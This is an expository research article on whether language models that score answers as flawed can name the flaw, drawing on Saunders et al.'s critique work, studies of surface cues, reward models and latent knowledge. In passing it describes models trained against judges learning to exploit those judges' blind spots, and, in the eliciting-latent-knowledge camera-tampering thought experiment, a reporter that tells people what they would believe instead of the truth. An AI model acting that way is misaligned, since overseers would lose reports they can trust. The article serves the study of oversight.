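# Does a model that marks an answer as flawed know what the flaw is?

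## How the gap between spotting a flaw and stating it is measured

A language model can judge whether an answer contains a mistake, or which of two answers is better. A model used this way is called a discriminator, and it returns only a verdict or a score, without a reason. The same model can also write a critique, which describes a specific flaw in words so that a person can check it. On some tasks, the model ranks flawed answers below sound ones more often than it can name what is wrong with them. This difference is called the discrimination–critique gap.

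The gap may exist because the model detects the flaw but does not state it, or because its verdict rests on something that tends to accompany flaws, such as the answer's length or tone. Which explanation is right matters because AI developers rely heavily on discriminators. Three kinds are common today. A reward model is trained to score answers, usually on human preferences or on labels of which answers are correct. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, an approach that Jan Leike, then co-head of a safety team at OpenAI, described in an interview with Filan (2023), *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. The web page *Generator-Validator Gap* groups such systems with the practice of drawing several answers and keeping the one that scores best, because all of them benefit from models often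 being better at judging answers than at writing them.

### One model in three roles

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method for measuring the gap in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their GPT-3-era models are long obsolete, so the results are of historical interest, but the definitions are still the natural place to start.

The group wanted AI assistants to help people check answers that are too difficult to check alone. An assistant that can tell an answer is bad but cannot show a person why is of little use for this. So they compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (saying whether an answer has any flaw) and critiquing (naming a flaw).

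The main task was topic-based summarization, in which the model summarizes one aspect of a text. In one example, the text is a story about a quiet king who is addressed at the end as "Minecraft Steve", and the question asks for the setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

OpenAI paid contractors to write summaries, judge summaries that models had written, and write critiques of them. Saunders and colleagues then fine-tuned a single model on all of this material, so a gap between judging and critiquing can't be explained by the judge and the critic being different models, one better than the other. They also expected that any mistake the model "knows about" while answering would be available to it while critiquing. Joint training doesn't ensure equal practice at both tasks, though. For summarization,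 the training set held 31,279 verdicts and 15,277 critiques. A critique contains far more text than a yes or a no, so the counts alone don't show which skill was trained better.

To produce the verdicts the discriminator learned from, labelers listed critiques of each answer, and the researchers counted the answer as flawless if and only if the list was empty. The discriminator therefore learned to predict whether a labeler would write a critique, which is close to whether the answer has a flaw but not the same. In a separate experiment, labelers working alone found something to criticize in 54% of model-written answers, while labelers who could see eight model-written critiques found something in 78%. The authors concede that some of the extra critiques were nit-picks, but the labels evidently missed real flaws too.

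To get a graded score out of a yes-or-no task, the researchers looked at the probabilities the model gives to the two words when asked whether an answer has a flaw:

critiqueability score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, "No" 0.10 and other words the rest, the score is 0.75. In the paper's samples, a reply of "No answer" to a question about domestic violence statistics scored 0.921, and labelers accepted most of the model's critiques of it. A one-sentence answer about the accompaniment of Bach's motets scored 0.178, and labelers rejected all three of the model's critiques.

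The critique task differs in that its prompt already contains the "Yes", so the model has to criticize even a perfect answer.

### Best-of-2

A score between 0 and 1 and a sentence of English have no common unit. Saunders and colleagues solved this by using both for the same job, which is choosing between answers. They call the general procedure best-of-N and used N = 2 for their main results:

1. The model draws two answers to one question.
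2. On the discriminator side, the researchers keep the answer with the lower critiqueability score.
3. On the critique side, the model writes one critique of each answer. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer that comes off better. An invalid critique counts as the least severe. (That a person does the checking gives the critique side some help.)
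4. Labelers compare the kept answer with an ordinary answer from the same model. The share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting half, is the win rate.

The discrimination–critique gap ("CD gap" in the paper) is the win rate from step 2 minus the win rate from step 3. A positive value means that answers picked using the scores are better than those picked using the critiques.

An ordinary answer beats another ordinary answer half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. The paper gives the ceiling, which is the win rate of a perfect selector, as 1 − 1/(2N). This formula follows if the ordinary answer is one of the N answers the model drew. With probability 1/N, it is the same answer the selector kept, and the tie counts as one half. Otherwise, the kept answer wins. The total is 1 − 1/N + 1/(2N), or 0.75 for N = 2. A replication that compares the kept answer with a newly drawn one would have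 a lower ceiling of N/(N+1), or two thirds for N = 2, provided that no two answers are equally good.

Where an answer is simply right or wrong, no comparison by labelers is necessary. Write 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If x is the kept answer and y the ordinary one, the expression (1 + x − y)/2 equals 1 for a win, one half for a tie and 0 for a loss. Averaging it over many questions gives the paper's conversion:

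win rate = (1 + ACC − ACC_G)/2

Here ACC is the accuracy of the kept answers and ACC_G is the accuracy of the generator's ordinary answers. To see how large the gap might be, suppose the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. Then 36% of pairs contain two right answers, 16% contain two wrong ones, and 48% contain one of each. The choice affects accuracy only in the mixed pairs. If the discriminator chooses correctly in three quarters of them, accuracy is 36% + 36% = 72% and the win rate is 0.56. If choosing by critique is correct in two thirds of them, accuracy is 68% and the win rate is 0.54. The gap is 0.02 in win rate, or four percentage points in accuracy.

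By the same arithmetic, even a perfect selector gets a win rate of only (1 + p(1 − p))/2, where p is the model's ordinary accuracy. That is 0.625 when p is 50% and about 0.545 when p is 90%. A small gap on a task that the model nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, may therefore only reflect a lack of mixed pairs. For the tasks with a known right answer, Saunders and colleagues plotted a perfect selector's performance next to the model's, so readers can see how well the model could have done.

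Comparing answers to the same question tests the discriminator better than counting how often its verdict is right, mainly because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are hard, with 90% of answers flawed, and half are easy, with 10% flawed. A discriminator that reads only the question can be right 90% of the time by calling every answer to a hard question flawed and every answer to an easy one sound. But it would do no better than chance at choosing between two answers to the same question, because the difficulty is the same for both. Better models also write fewer flawed answers. The share of outputs in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest, so a fixed threshold on the score would mean different things for different models.

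Pairing controls for whatever the two answers share, but it leaves all their differences, including length, wording and tone as well as flaws.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compares critiquing with generating, so its figures don't measure this gap, though they may look as if they do. It tests eight models, using a much stronger model's judgment as a stand-in for the truth. The stronger model agreed with the verdicts in their critiques 88% to 96% of the time, while the eight models answered 16% to 99% of the questions correctly. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered 15.7% correctly, but the stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its verdicts. Because the agreement covers only the verdict, a critique with the right verdict and the wrong reason can pass. *RealCritic* (2025) makes this objection to an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, which rated a critique as good whenever its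 verdict was correct. That scoring rule would itself make the gap almost disappear.

### A positive gap on some tasks and a negative one on others

Saunders and colleagues tested summarization and four synthetic tasks for which a short program can check both the answer and the critique. In one of these, 3-SAT, the model gets a logical formula made of many small clauses and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. RACE consists of multiple-choice reading questions from exams.

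| Task | What a critique has to name | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | Something missing, inaccurate or incoherent in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT | A clause that the proposed values leave unsatisfied | Positive |
| Addition of six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| RACE | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer | Negative |
| Alphabetizing a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |

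The main text lists only addition and RACE as having a negative gap; an appendix adds alphabetizing. The authors suspect that the negative values come from the outside check on the critiques. Answers chosen by score and answers chosen by critique both beat an ordinary answer, except where a model could not do the task at all.

The paper repeats the measurements on five models of increasing capability. The gap stayed roughly constant on summarization. It may have shrunk as models improved on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on RACE, where critiques were already close to the best possible performance. The paper calls the gaps task-specific and draws no general law from them.

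The summarization gap depends somewhat on how many critiques the model writes. One sampled answer, about the tension in a short story, scored 0.879 for critiqueability. Labelers accepted two of the model's eight critiques of it, so a single critique chosen at random would have failed three times in four. When Saunders and colleagues showed a person eight critiques of each answer, critique performance improved but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

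### What the authors concluded, and the doubt they raised themselves

The paper infers from the positive gap on summarization that even large models may have "relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate as critiques". OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), omits the "may" and says the result indicates that models know about some problems they do not articulate.

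A model could plausibly recognize a flaw without being able to state it. The paper gives the example of people, who tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. This gap matters when a model can recognize a misleading answer and people cannot, because people then depend on the model to point out what misleads them. If the gap persisted as models grew, people would be left without that help.

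But the measurement shows only that the critiqueability score predicts which of two answers labelers will prefer better than the model's critiques do. The score could reflect the flaw, or anything else that separates good answers from bad ones in this set of texts.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that, on summarization, the discriminator may be able to recognize from the writing style which labeler gave an answer, and guess that this labeler's answers tend to have flaws, without knowing what the flaws are. They give this as a reason to expect the gap to be harder to close on realistic tasks, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that the gap consists of knowledge about flaws.

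The suggestion could hold even though the model, not a labeler, wrote the answers in the pairs. The model learned to summarize by imitating 6,235 summaries from a pool of labelers. Suppose one labeler writes clipped summaries and often leaves out something important, while another writes full sentences and is more careful. A model that imitates both will sometimes produce summaries in each style, and it may well copy the omissions along with the clipped sentences. The discriminator was trained on labelers' verdicts on model-written summaries, so it could have learned that clipped ones attract criticism. Given one summary of each kind, it can then prefer the fuller one without using the passage. When the model has to write a critique, however, it can't validly cite the clipped style as a flaw.

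This would produce a positive gap even if the model had no unspoken knowledge of any flaw. In an invented example, half the summaries are clipped, and 60% of the clipped ones and 40% of the others are flawed. Half of all pairs then contain one clipped summary and one that isn't. A discriminator that judges by manner alone picks a sound summary 60% of the time in those pairs and 50% of the time in the rest, or 55% overall against a baseline of 50%. By the conversion above, that is a win rate of 0.525. If choosing by the critiques does no better than chance, the gap is 0.025.

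The paper offers this possibility as an example and does not establish that OpenAI's models did anything of the sort. Older work makes the first step believable. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, a much smaller language model, to identify which crowdworker had written an example in three language datasets. On one of them, a set of commonsense questions, it recognized each of the five most productive writers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) between 0.76 and 0.91. On another, MNLI, which has 380 writers, the scores stayed below 0.5. When Geva and colleagues also gave the model each writer's identity as an input, accuracy on the actual task rose by between 1.6 and 4.2 points, although the rise on the commonsense questions could have been chance. Because people wrote all of those texts, the experiment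 does not support the further step, that a model's imitation of a labeler is recognizable and carries that labeler's faults.

In a February 2023 talk, Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, proposed testing oversight methods on pairs of answers, one of which had a flaw deliberately planted in it. A listener raised the related objection that a model might detect the tampering instead of the flaw. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, agreed and said that removing such spurious correlations "could be quite difficult".

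According to the paper, the model cannot be recognizing labelers on the synthetic tasks. A program supplied the demonstrations, so there were no labelers to imitate, and an answer made up of digits or truth values leaves little room for personal style. The positive gap on 3-SAT therefore needs another explanation. The model may register that a clause fails and then name the wrong one, which is the kind of case the gap is meant to capture. The discriminator could also be relying on how often each variable is negated. If a variable appears in a formula mostly in negated form, setting it to true will tend to break more clauses than setting it to false. A discriminator that had learned to add up such tendencies could prefer the correct values more often than chance without locating a failing clause.

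## Deciding what will count as knowing the flaw

A discriminator might judge 3-SAT answers only by how often each variable is negated. People who agree on every fact about how it works could still disagree about whether it knows that an answer is flawed, because they mean different things by "know". A tester therefore needs to set a standard before running any experiment. Otherwise, almost any discriminator that beats chance will count as knowing something in some sense of the word.

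Suppose a newspaper article says a town council approved a bridge in 1913 and the bridge opened in 1931. One summary says the bridge opened in 1913, while another gives the correct year. Both years appear in the article, so a discriminator can't catch the error by looking for a number that isn't in the article.

### Five levels of evidence

| Level | Result with the bridge summaries | What the tester may claim |
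|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Over many such pairs, the discriminator rates the summary with the wrong date lower more often than chance | The score helps in choosing between answers of this kind |
| Relation | The preference disappears when the tester removes the article or substitutes another | The verdict depends on how the summary relates to the article |
| Flaw dependence | Changing 1913 to 1931 and nothing else improves the rating, and harmless edits don't | The verdict depends on this flaw |
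| Location | When the tester asks where the error is, the model picks out the date | The model can direct a person to the place to check |
| Statement | The model writes that the bridge opened in 1931 and that 1913 was the year of approval | The model can give a person a reason to reject the summary |

Prediction is the weakest of these results because a model can reach a correct verdict in many ways, and counting correct verdicts would not distinguish them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorts the written reasoning of models that judged answers after hearing from a proposer and, in some formats, a critic. One judge, gpt-oss, worked the problem out itself when the format gave it no agreement between the two to rely on. When it had opening statements from both, it took shortcuts, even when its verdict was correct. One of the paper's examples of a shortcut is restating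 a debater's claim as if that were verification.

A result at the relation level rules out a discriminator that reads only the summary, but it doesn't show that the discriminator checks the date. Summaries with wrong dates may also tend to leave out more of the article, so a discriminator could flag them by measuring how much of the article each summary covers. That would require the article, but not a comparison of the years.

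Flaw dependence comes close to what philosophers call sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives Robert Nozick's version, which is that if the proposition had been false, the person wouldn't have believed it. Here the proposition is that the summary is flawed, so correcting the date should change the verdict. The tester needs many such corrections, and some edits of similar size that leave the summary true, such as replacing "1931" with "the early 1930s".

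Even then, the result covers only the kind of flaw that the tester varied. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. The order of the judges from best to worst on invented facts was nearly the reverse of their order on omitted qualifications, with a rank correlation of −0.86. Seven judges is a small sample for a correlation, but the result is reason enough not to treat a judge's success with wrong dates as evidence of how it handles omissions.

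Testing whether a model can locate the flaw also has a weakness, since the model might point to the date merely because summaries often get dates wrong. It would then point to the date in sound summaries too, so the tester needs to include some of those.

The statement level needs a rule for when a critique names the right flaw. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in designs for machine learning research, has a usefully strict one. The critique must identify the altered element, the direction of the change and why the change is a flaw. "The date needs checking" fails, and so does "the date is too late", because 1913 is too early. "The date is too early, since the article has the bridge opening in 1931" passes. The grader may not combine separate remarks to make a match. A critique that finds some other plausible flaw is counted separately.

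A model can often give a correct verdict without giving a correct reason for it. Li and colleagues asked a separate model whether the explanation accompanying each correct verdict identified the relevant error or point of comparison, or merely restated the verdict. On a set of harder items, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations passed, but only 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's did. The two percentages cover different items because the study counted each Gemini model's explanations only where that model's verdict was correct. It is also unclear whether Flash noticed the flaws and explained them badly or reached its verdicts some other way.

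A model can state the date error even if its verdict never depended on it, so a level in the table doesn't always include those above it. When someone asks for a critique, the model can compare the summary with the article again, and it may find the error only then. This is especially likely when the prompt states that the answer is flawed, as the critique prompt of Saunders and colleagues did. To support the claim that a model knew about a flaw and didn't say so, the tester needs both a verdict that depends on the flaw and a critique that fails to state it.

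### What the verdict may be responding to

A labeler's writing style is a cue unrelated to the error. If OpenAI had hired other people, any connection between clipped prose and mistakes might have disappeared or reversed. In this case, there is nothing valid to include in a critique.

Other cues have the same cause as the error. Suppose the author was unsure when the bridge opened and wrote that it "reportedly opened around 1913". The author's doubt produced both the hedge and the mistake. The hedge is better evidence than style, because it concerns this particular answer and doesn't depend on who was hired. A critique that the summary hedges where the article doesn't would be true, and perhaps fair. It would give a reader a reason to check the date, but it wouldn't identify the date as wrong.

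Wording alone can change a judge's verdict. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that expressions of certainty or doubt affected all five judges it tested. On instruction-following tasks, when emphatic certainty was added to one answer, judges chose the neutral answer more often. More capable judges were less susceptible, and all five are now old models.

The discriminator may also react to an answer's improbability. A model that only half remembers a fact tends to produce something odd, to which another model may assign a low probability. But text can also be improbable for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge answers from all four. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other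 judges. Judges also assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token, and adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. The researchers treat that figure as descriptive, so something else may drive both the probability and the preference. If an answer is improbable only because its style is unfamiliar, reacting to that is no better evidence of knowing the flaw than reacting to a labeler's style.

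An improbability signal also misses errors that seem familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied this in models' internal states rather than their written verdicts. They had Llama-3-8B complete factual sentences and sorted its errors by whether it had relied on something it had learned about the subject. They tested this by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. For example, a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is using a real association between the two, while one that gives Portland as the birthplace of an obscure Brenda Johnston is guessing.

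Existing detection methods separated the guesses from correct completions well, with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For errors based on a real association, the AUROC was only about 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. Since guesses made up 7,381 of the 8,787 errors, a detector of failed recall would still do well overall. But it might do badly in the bridge example, because 1913 really is part of the bridge's history.

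The signal could also come either from features of the question that any model can pick up, such as its subject area, or from states private to the answering model, such as whether it retrieved a fact. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates these by training classifiers to predict whether a model will answer correctly, using either that model's internal states or another model's. If the other model's states predict this equally well, there is no reason to credit the answering model with special knowledge of its own mistakes.

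The remaining possibility is that the discriminator responds to the error itself, which here is the conflict between the summary's 1913 and the article's 1931. This is the only case in which the verdict depends on what a good critique would have to contain.

### Is recognition without reasons knowledge?

There is a respectable case that a model can know what is wrong with an answer it marks as flawed, even if it can't explain the flaw. The person in Saunders and colleagues' example who tells cats from dogs at a glance surely knows that the photograph shows a cat, even if they can't explain how. Reliabilism, a family of theories in philosophy, supports this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that caused it. Perception and memory count as reliable processes, unlike wishful thinking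 and guesswork. The believer doesn't need to be able to argue for the belief.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition of this kind for language models. They pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method puts the correct answer higher, without taking reasons into account. If "1931" scores higher than four out of five wrong years, the model's knowledge of when the bridge opened is 0.8.

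Reliabilism requires more than beating chance, however. The encyclopedia puts the required share of true beliefs well above one half, so a discriminator that judges by style and picks the better summary 55% of the time wouldn't qualify as knowing the flaw. Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. The same discriminator might be excellent on summaries that imitate one pool of labelers and useless on those that imitate another. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a tester has to deal with it by specifying the range of answers over which the discriminator must be reliable.

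The best-known objection comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man called Norman with perfectly reliable clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. BonJour's intuition is that Norman's belief isn't justified, even though a reliable process produced it. An overseer who sees only a critiqueability score of 0.9 is in a similar position, unless they have checked the discriminator's record. If they have, they are justified in relying on the score, whether or not we decide that the model itself knows the flaw. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for what it calls reflective knowledge.

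On the opposing view, only information about this particular flaw counts as knowing the flaw. The argument for this is mostly practical. Saunders and colleagues hope to use the gap as a measure of headroom, or how much better the critiques could become. There is headroom only if the verdict rests on something a critique could contain. A discriminator that relies on clipped prose as a cue might be right about 90% of pairs and still have no information about the bridge. Training it to disclose more of the information it has wouldn't improve its critiques, though training it to compare dates might.

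This standard suits the claim about hidden knowledge, which concerns what a model could have said, even though it can seem too narrow. An experienced editor who distrusts a summary because it reads like guesswork has good evidence that it is flawed, and it seems fair to say that the editor knows this, or at least has reason to believe it, even before finding the mistake. But the editor doesn't yet know what the flaw is, and so couldn't be accused of withholding it.

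For ranking answers, the broader standard is usually enough. A user who generates two summaries and keeps the better one benefits from any cue that continues to predict quality. Training a model against the discriminator is riskier because it can break the connection between the cue and quality. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites findings that reward models favour surface forms such as length, and that models trained against judges that have no reference answer learn to exploit the errors those judges accept. Saunders and colleagues are wary of simply training on a discriminator, even one that looks excellent, partly because people would have little insight into how the resulting system will generalize. They would prefer a process whose steps people can understand.

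The narrower standard is more useful to a human overseer. With only a score, the overseer must either trust the model or check the whole summary, but with a critique about the date, they can look up one sentence.

### Knowledge that may not fit into words

A tester who adopts the narrower standard should not assume that all the information about a flaw can be put into a critique. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this worry through a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. The paper argues that the model must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict the picture correctly.

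They then add a second component, the reporter, which learns to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand. A reporter that truthfully translates the predictor's information will match those answers, but so will one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. People therefore can't tell from the training data which kind they have, and only the truthful one will report tampering that they can't detect.

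A model that learns to write critiques from labelers presents the same ambiguity. It may learn to report flaws, or to write what a labeler would have written. These would produce different critiques when an answer has a flaw that labelers miss.

The report also raises the harder problem that a model's concepts may not match human ones. Christiano and colleagues think it possible that language models do some of their thinking in ways "that may not have short explanations". If so, a model could use information about a flaw without being able to express it in a critique. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work and accept that the gap might remain large even after much effort.

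The thought experiment gives limited support to claims about discriminators. A model needs information about the tampering to predict an entire video of a room afterwards, but a discriminator outputs only a single number, which it could get right from style, hedging or coverage. Inexpressible knowledge is also a poor explanation for a model's failure to mention a wrong date, which anyone could describe in a sentence. That explanation is more plausible for a vague fault, such as a summary that misjudges the tension in a story. A tester who wants to rule it out should use flaws with short, checkable descriptions.

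### When a failed critique misleads

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model had no information about the flaw because its critique fails to identify it. The critique may be about a different flaw. If it objects that the bridge summary leaves out the cost, it may be valid, but the tester still can't tell whether the model detected the problem with the date.

Sometimes a model identifies the flaw in its reasoning but leaves it out of its final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to faulty premises in requests for recommendations. When a model detected the faulty premise in its reasoning, its final answer didn't mention it about 27% of the time. For one group of errors, the figure was 73%. A grader who read only the final answers would have counted these as failures to notice the premise.

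Gekhman and colleagues report a more extreme result from about 1,700 factual questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open-weight models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to recognize correct answers. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it and the researchers had to add it by hand. If the ranking reflects the fact in question, then failing to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts doesn't show that the information is missing. But the classifier might rank the added answer first for some other reason, so that assumption needs the same scrutiny as a discriminator's verdict.

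A model may also leave out something it considers unimportant. *DistressBench* (2026), which grades replies to people in crisis, points out that the output is the same whether a model chose to omit something or couldn't provide it. It therefore then asked 22 models about what their replies had lacked. Where a reply had left out actionable resources, 39.4% of the models' justifications explicitly endorsed the omission. Likewise, a critic that noticed a wrong year but considered it trivial would look the same as one that missed it.

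Before concluding that the model lacks the information, the tester should let it write several critiques and ask it directly whether the bridge opened in 1913. Some of the direct questions should be about correct dates, or a model that calls every date wrong would pass. A direct question also tells the model where to look, so a model that answers correctly can find the error with that help but may not have used the error in its original verdict.

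## Finding the surface cues that predict which answers are flawed

The first step, before running the discriminator, is to list the surface cues that might go with flawed answers and measure how well they predict the labels. If a simple program that counts words and bullet points picks the sound answer from most pairs, a discriminator that does equally well on those pairs may be relying only on similar cues.

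### Seven cues and where they come from

| Cue | How it can come to go with flaws | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A long solution has more steps that can fail, and a long summary gives a labeler more to criticize | Words, sentences |
| Formatting | The source of the better answers happens to use more headings or fewer lists | Bullets, headings, bold text |
| Stock phrases | One source has a habitual opening or ending | Phrases much more common under one label |
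| Expressed confidence | The author hedges where the author is unsure | Hedges, emphatic words |
| Unfinished text | The model reaches its length limit | Missing last sentence or final answer |
| Author or generating model | Sound and flawed answers come from different sources | Share of flawed answers per source |
| Question difficulty | Hard questions attract more flawed answers | Prompt length, steps needed, failure rate of other attempts |

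Authorship is worth checking early because dataset builders often introduce this cue themselves. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how other reward-model benchmarks get their rejected answers. Some take them from a smaller model, some inject errors, as RM-Bench does, and some use answers that people or models rated lower. When a smaller model supplies the rejected answers, any habit in its prose predicts the label. Using one model to write all the answers doesn't fully solve the problem, since that model may imitate labelers who took different amounts of care, as Saunders and colleagues suspected of theirs.

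Answers can be labeled flawed because they were cut off, and this can go unnoticed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) had Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, solve grade-school math problems. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that gave a readable final result were correct. The second percentage leaves out answers without a readable result, so the two aren't directly comparable, but Kirin concludes that many of the original labels reflected the token limit rather than the arithmetic. Correctly marking an unfinished answer as flawed doesn't show that a discriminator can find a mistake in a calculation.

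Researchers use "confidence" both for the hedges and emphatic phrases in an answer and for the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, which a reader of the answer can't see. An audit with access to both should record them separately.

### Training a classifier on the surface alone

The main method is to train a deliberately limited classifier. The tester computes a few features that ignore what the answers say, such as the number of words or the share of commas, and fits a logistic regression. This simple model gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. For a pair of answers A and B, the inputs can be the differences between their features:

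s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, and Pr(A is the sound answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For example, d₁ might be the length of A minus the length of B, in words. Suppose length is the only feature and its weight is −0.01 per word. If A is 100 words longer than B, then s is −1 and the classifier gives A a 27% chance of being the sound answer.

The tester then measures the classifier's accuracy on questions it hasn't seen. Guessing gives 50% on pairs, but it is more useful to compare the classifier with the discriminator on the same pairs. If a classifier that only counts words reaches 65%, a discriminator's 66% is little evidence that it uses more than surface cues.

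Two mistakes can spoil the result, and both inflated figures in Kirin's earlier work. The first was splitting the data at random, which put material from the same source item in both the training and test sets. All the answers to one question should go in the same set. The second was showing the preferred answer first in every test pair, so a scorer that had learned to favour the first position did better than it should have. The formula above cannot favour a position because it has no constant term, so swapping A and B only reverses the sign of s.

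### What 65% accuracy from style means

Ma and colleagues ran this kind of check on their own benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers to every question. It received the user's list for the chosen answer and instructions to avoid what was on the list for the rejected one. A rejected answer is therefore meant to leave out what a particular user wanted and needn't contain an error, so it is only roughly comparable to a wrong answer.

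Human raters gave the rejected answers about 1.5 out of 5 for covering the user's points and the chosen ones about 4.9. The paper describes the two groups as equal in general quality, but the rejected answers scored between 0.27 and 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A judge that ignored the user's points could still use these differences to help identify the rejected answers.

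A single model wrote everything, so the clearest signs of authorship are absent, but writing under two opposite instructions could leave other signs. The group looked for these with two logistic regressions, trained on 80% of the users and tested on the rest. One used only the relative frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little content. The other used a stylometric vector, a list of five measurements of writing style: number of tokens, mean sentence length, variety of vocabulary, density of punctuation and number of sentences.

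| Classifier | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Stylometric vector | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Neither classifier exceeds 65%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that style does not reliably reveal which answer is which. This seems too generous, because the six reward models in their next test got between 59.5% and 68.0% right on the original answers, hardly better than counting function words. The comparison favours the classifiers, which learned from this benchmark's labels when the reward models didn't, so it doesn't show that the reward models rely on style. But it makes an accuracy in the sixties on these pairs poor evidence that a model uses the answers' content. Gemini-3-Flash did better as a judge, with 72% to 76%, even without the user's list.

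The classifiers may also be stronger than they look. They appear to label one answer at a time, while a reward model has the easier task of ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one. Suppose the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected answers are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and their means are d standard deviations apart. Accuracy is then Φ(d/2) on single answers and Φ(d/√2) on independent pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 65% on single answers (d = 0.77) therefore corresponds to about 71% on pairs.

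The paraphrase test is more informative because it examines the reward models' own verdicts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrote every answer with different words and syntax but the same meaning, and the six reward models judged the rewritten pairs. Their accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3 points. If the models had relied heavily on particular phrases, their accuracy should have dropped.

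The paraphrasing test doesn't rule out dependence on length or organization, which a rewrite may leave mostly unchanged. As evidence that paraphrasing erased the stylistic fingerprint, the paper reports that word overlap between chosen and rejected answers fell from 0.404 to 0.344. But a cue is a difference between the two answers, and lower overlap means they now differ more. A more convincing test would be to retrain the style classifiers on the rewritten answers and check whether their accuracy falls to 50%. The starting figures are also inconsistent. The largest Skywork reward model has an accuracy of 62.0% before paraphrasing in this test, but it averages 68.5% in the paper's main table. That difference is three times the largest effect of paraphrasing.

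### Looking for individual patterns

A tester has to choose a style classifier's features and may not think of the right ones. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes patterns, such as "the response exceeds 300 words", writing each as a line of code that returns true or false. The procedure runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of patterns tried. It then repeats the test on held-out data.

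The strength of each pattern appears as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses in six parts. These are some of the patterns it found:

| Part | Pattern in the response | Goes with | Odds ratio | Share of responses with the pattern that have this label |
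|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

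The last two columns together give the share of responses without the pattern that are chosen. In the Factuality part, 47% of responses with headings are chosen, and an odds ratio of 2.83 implies about 24% for responses without them. A response with headings is therefore about twice as likely to be chosen, although most responses with headings are rejected.

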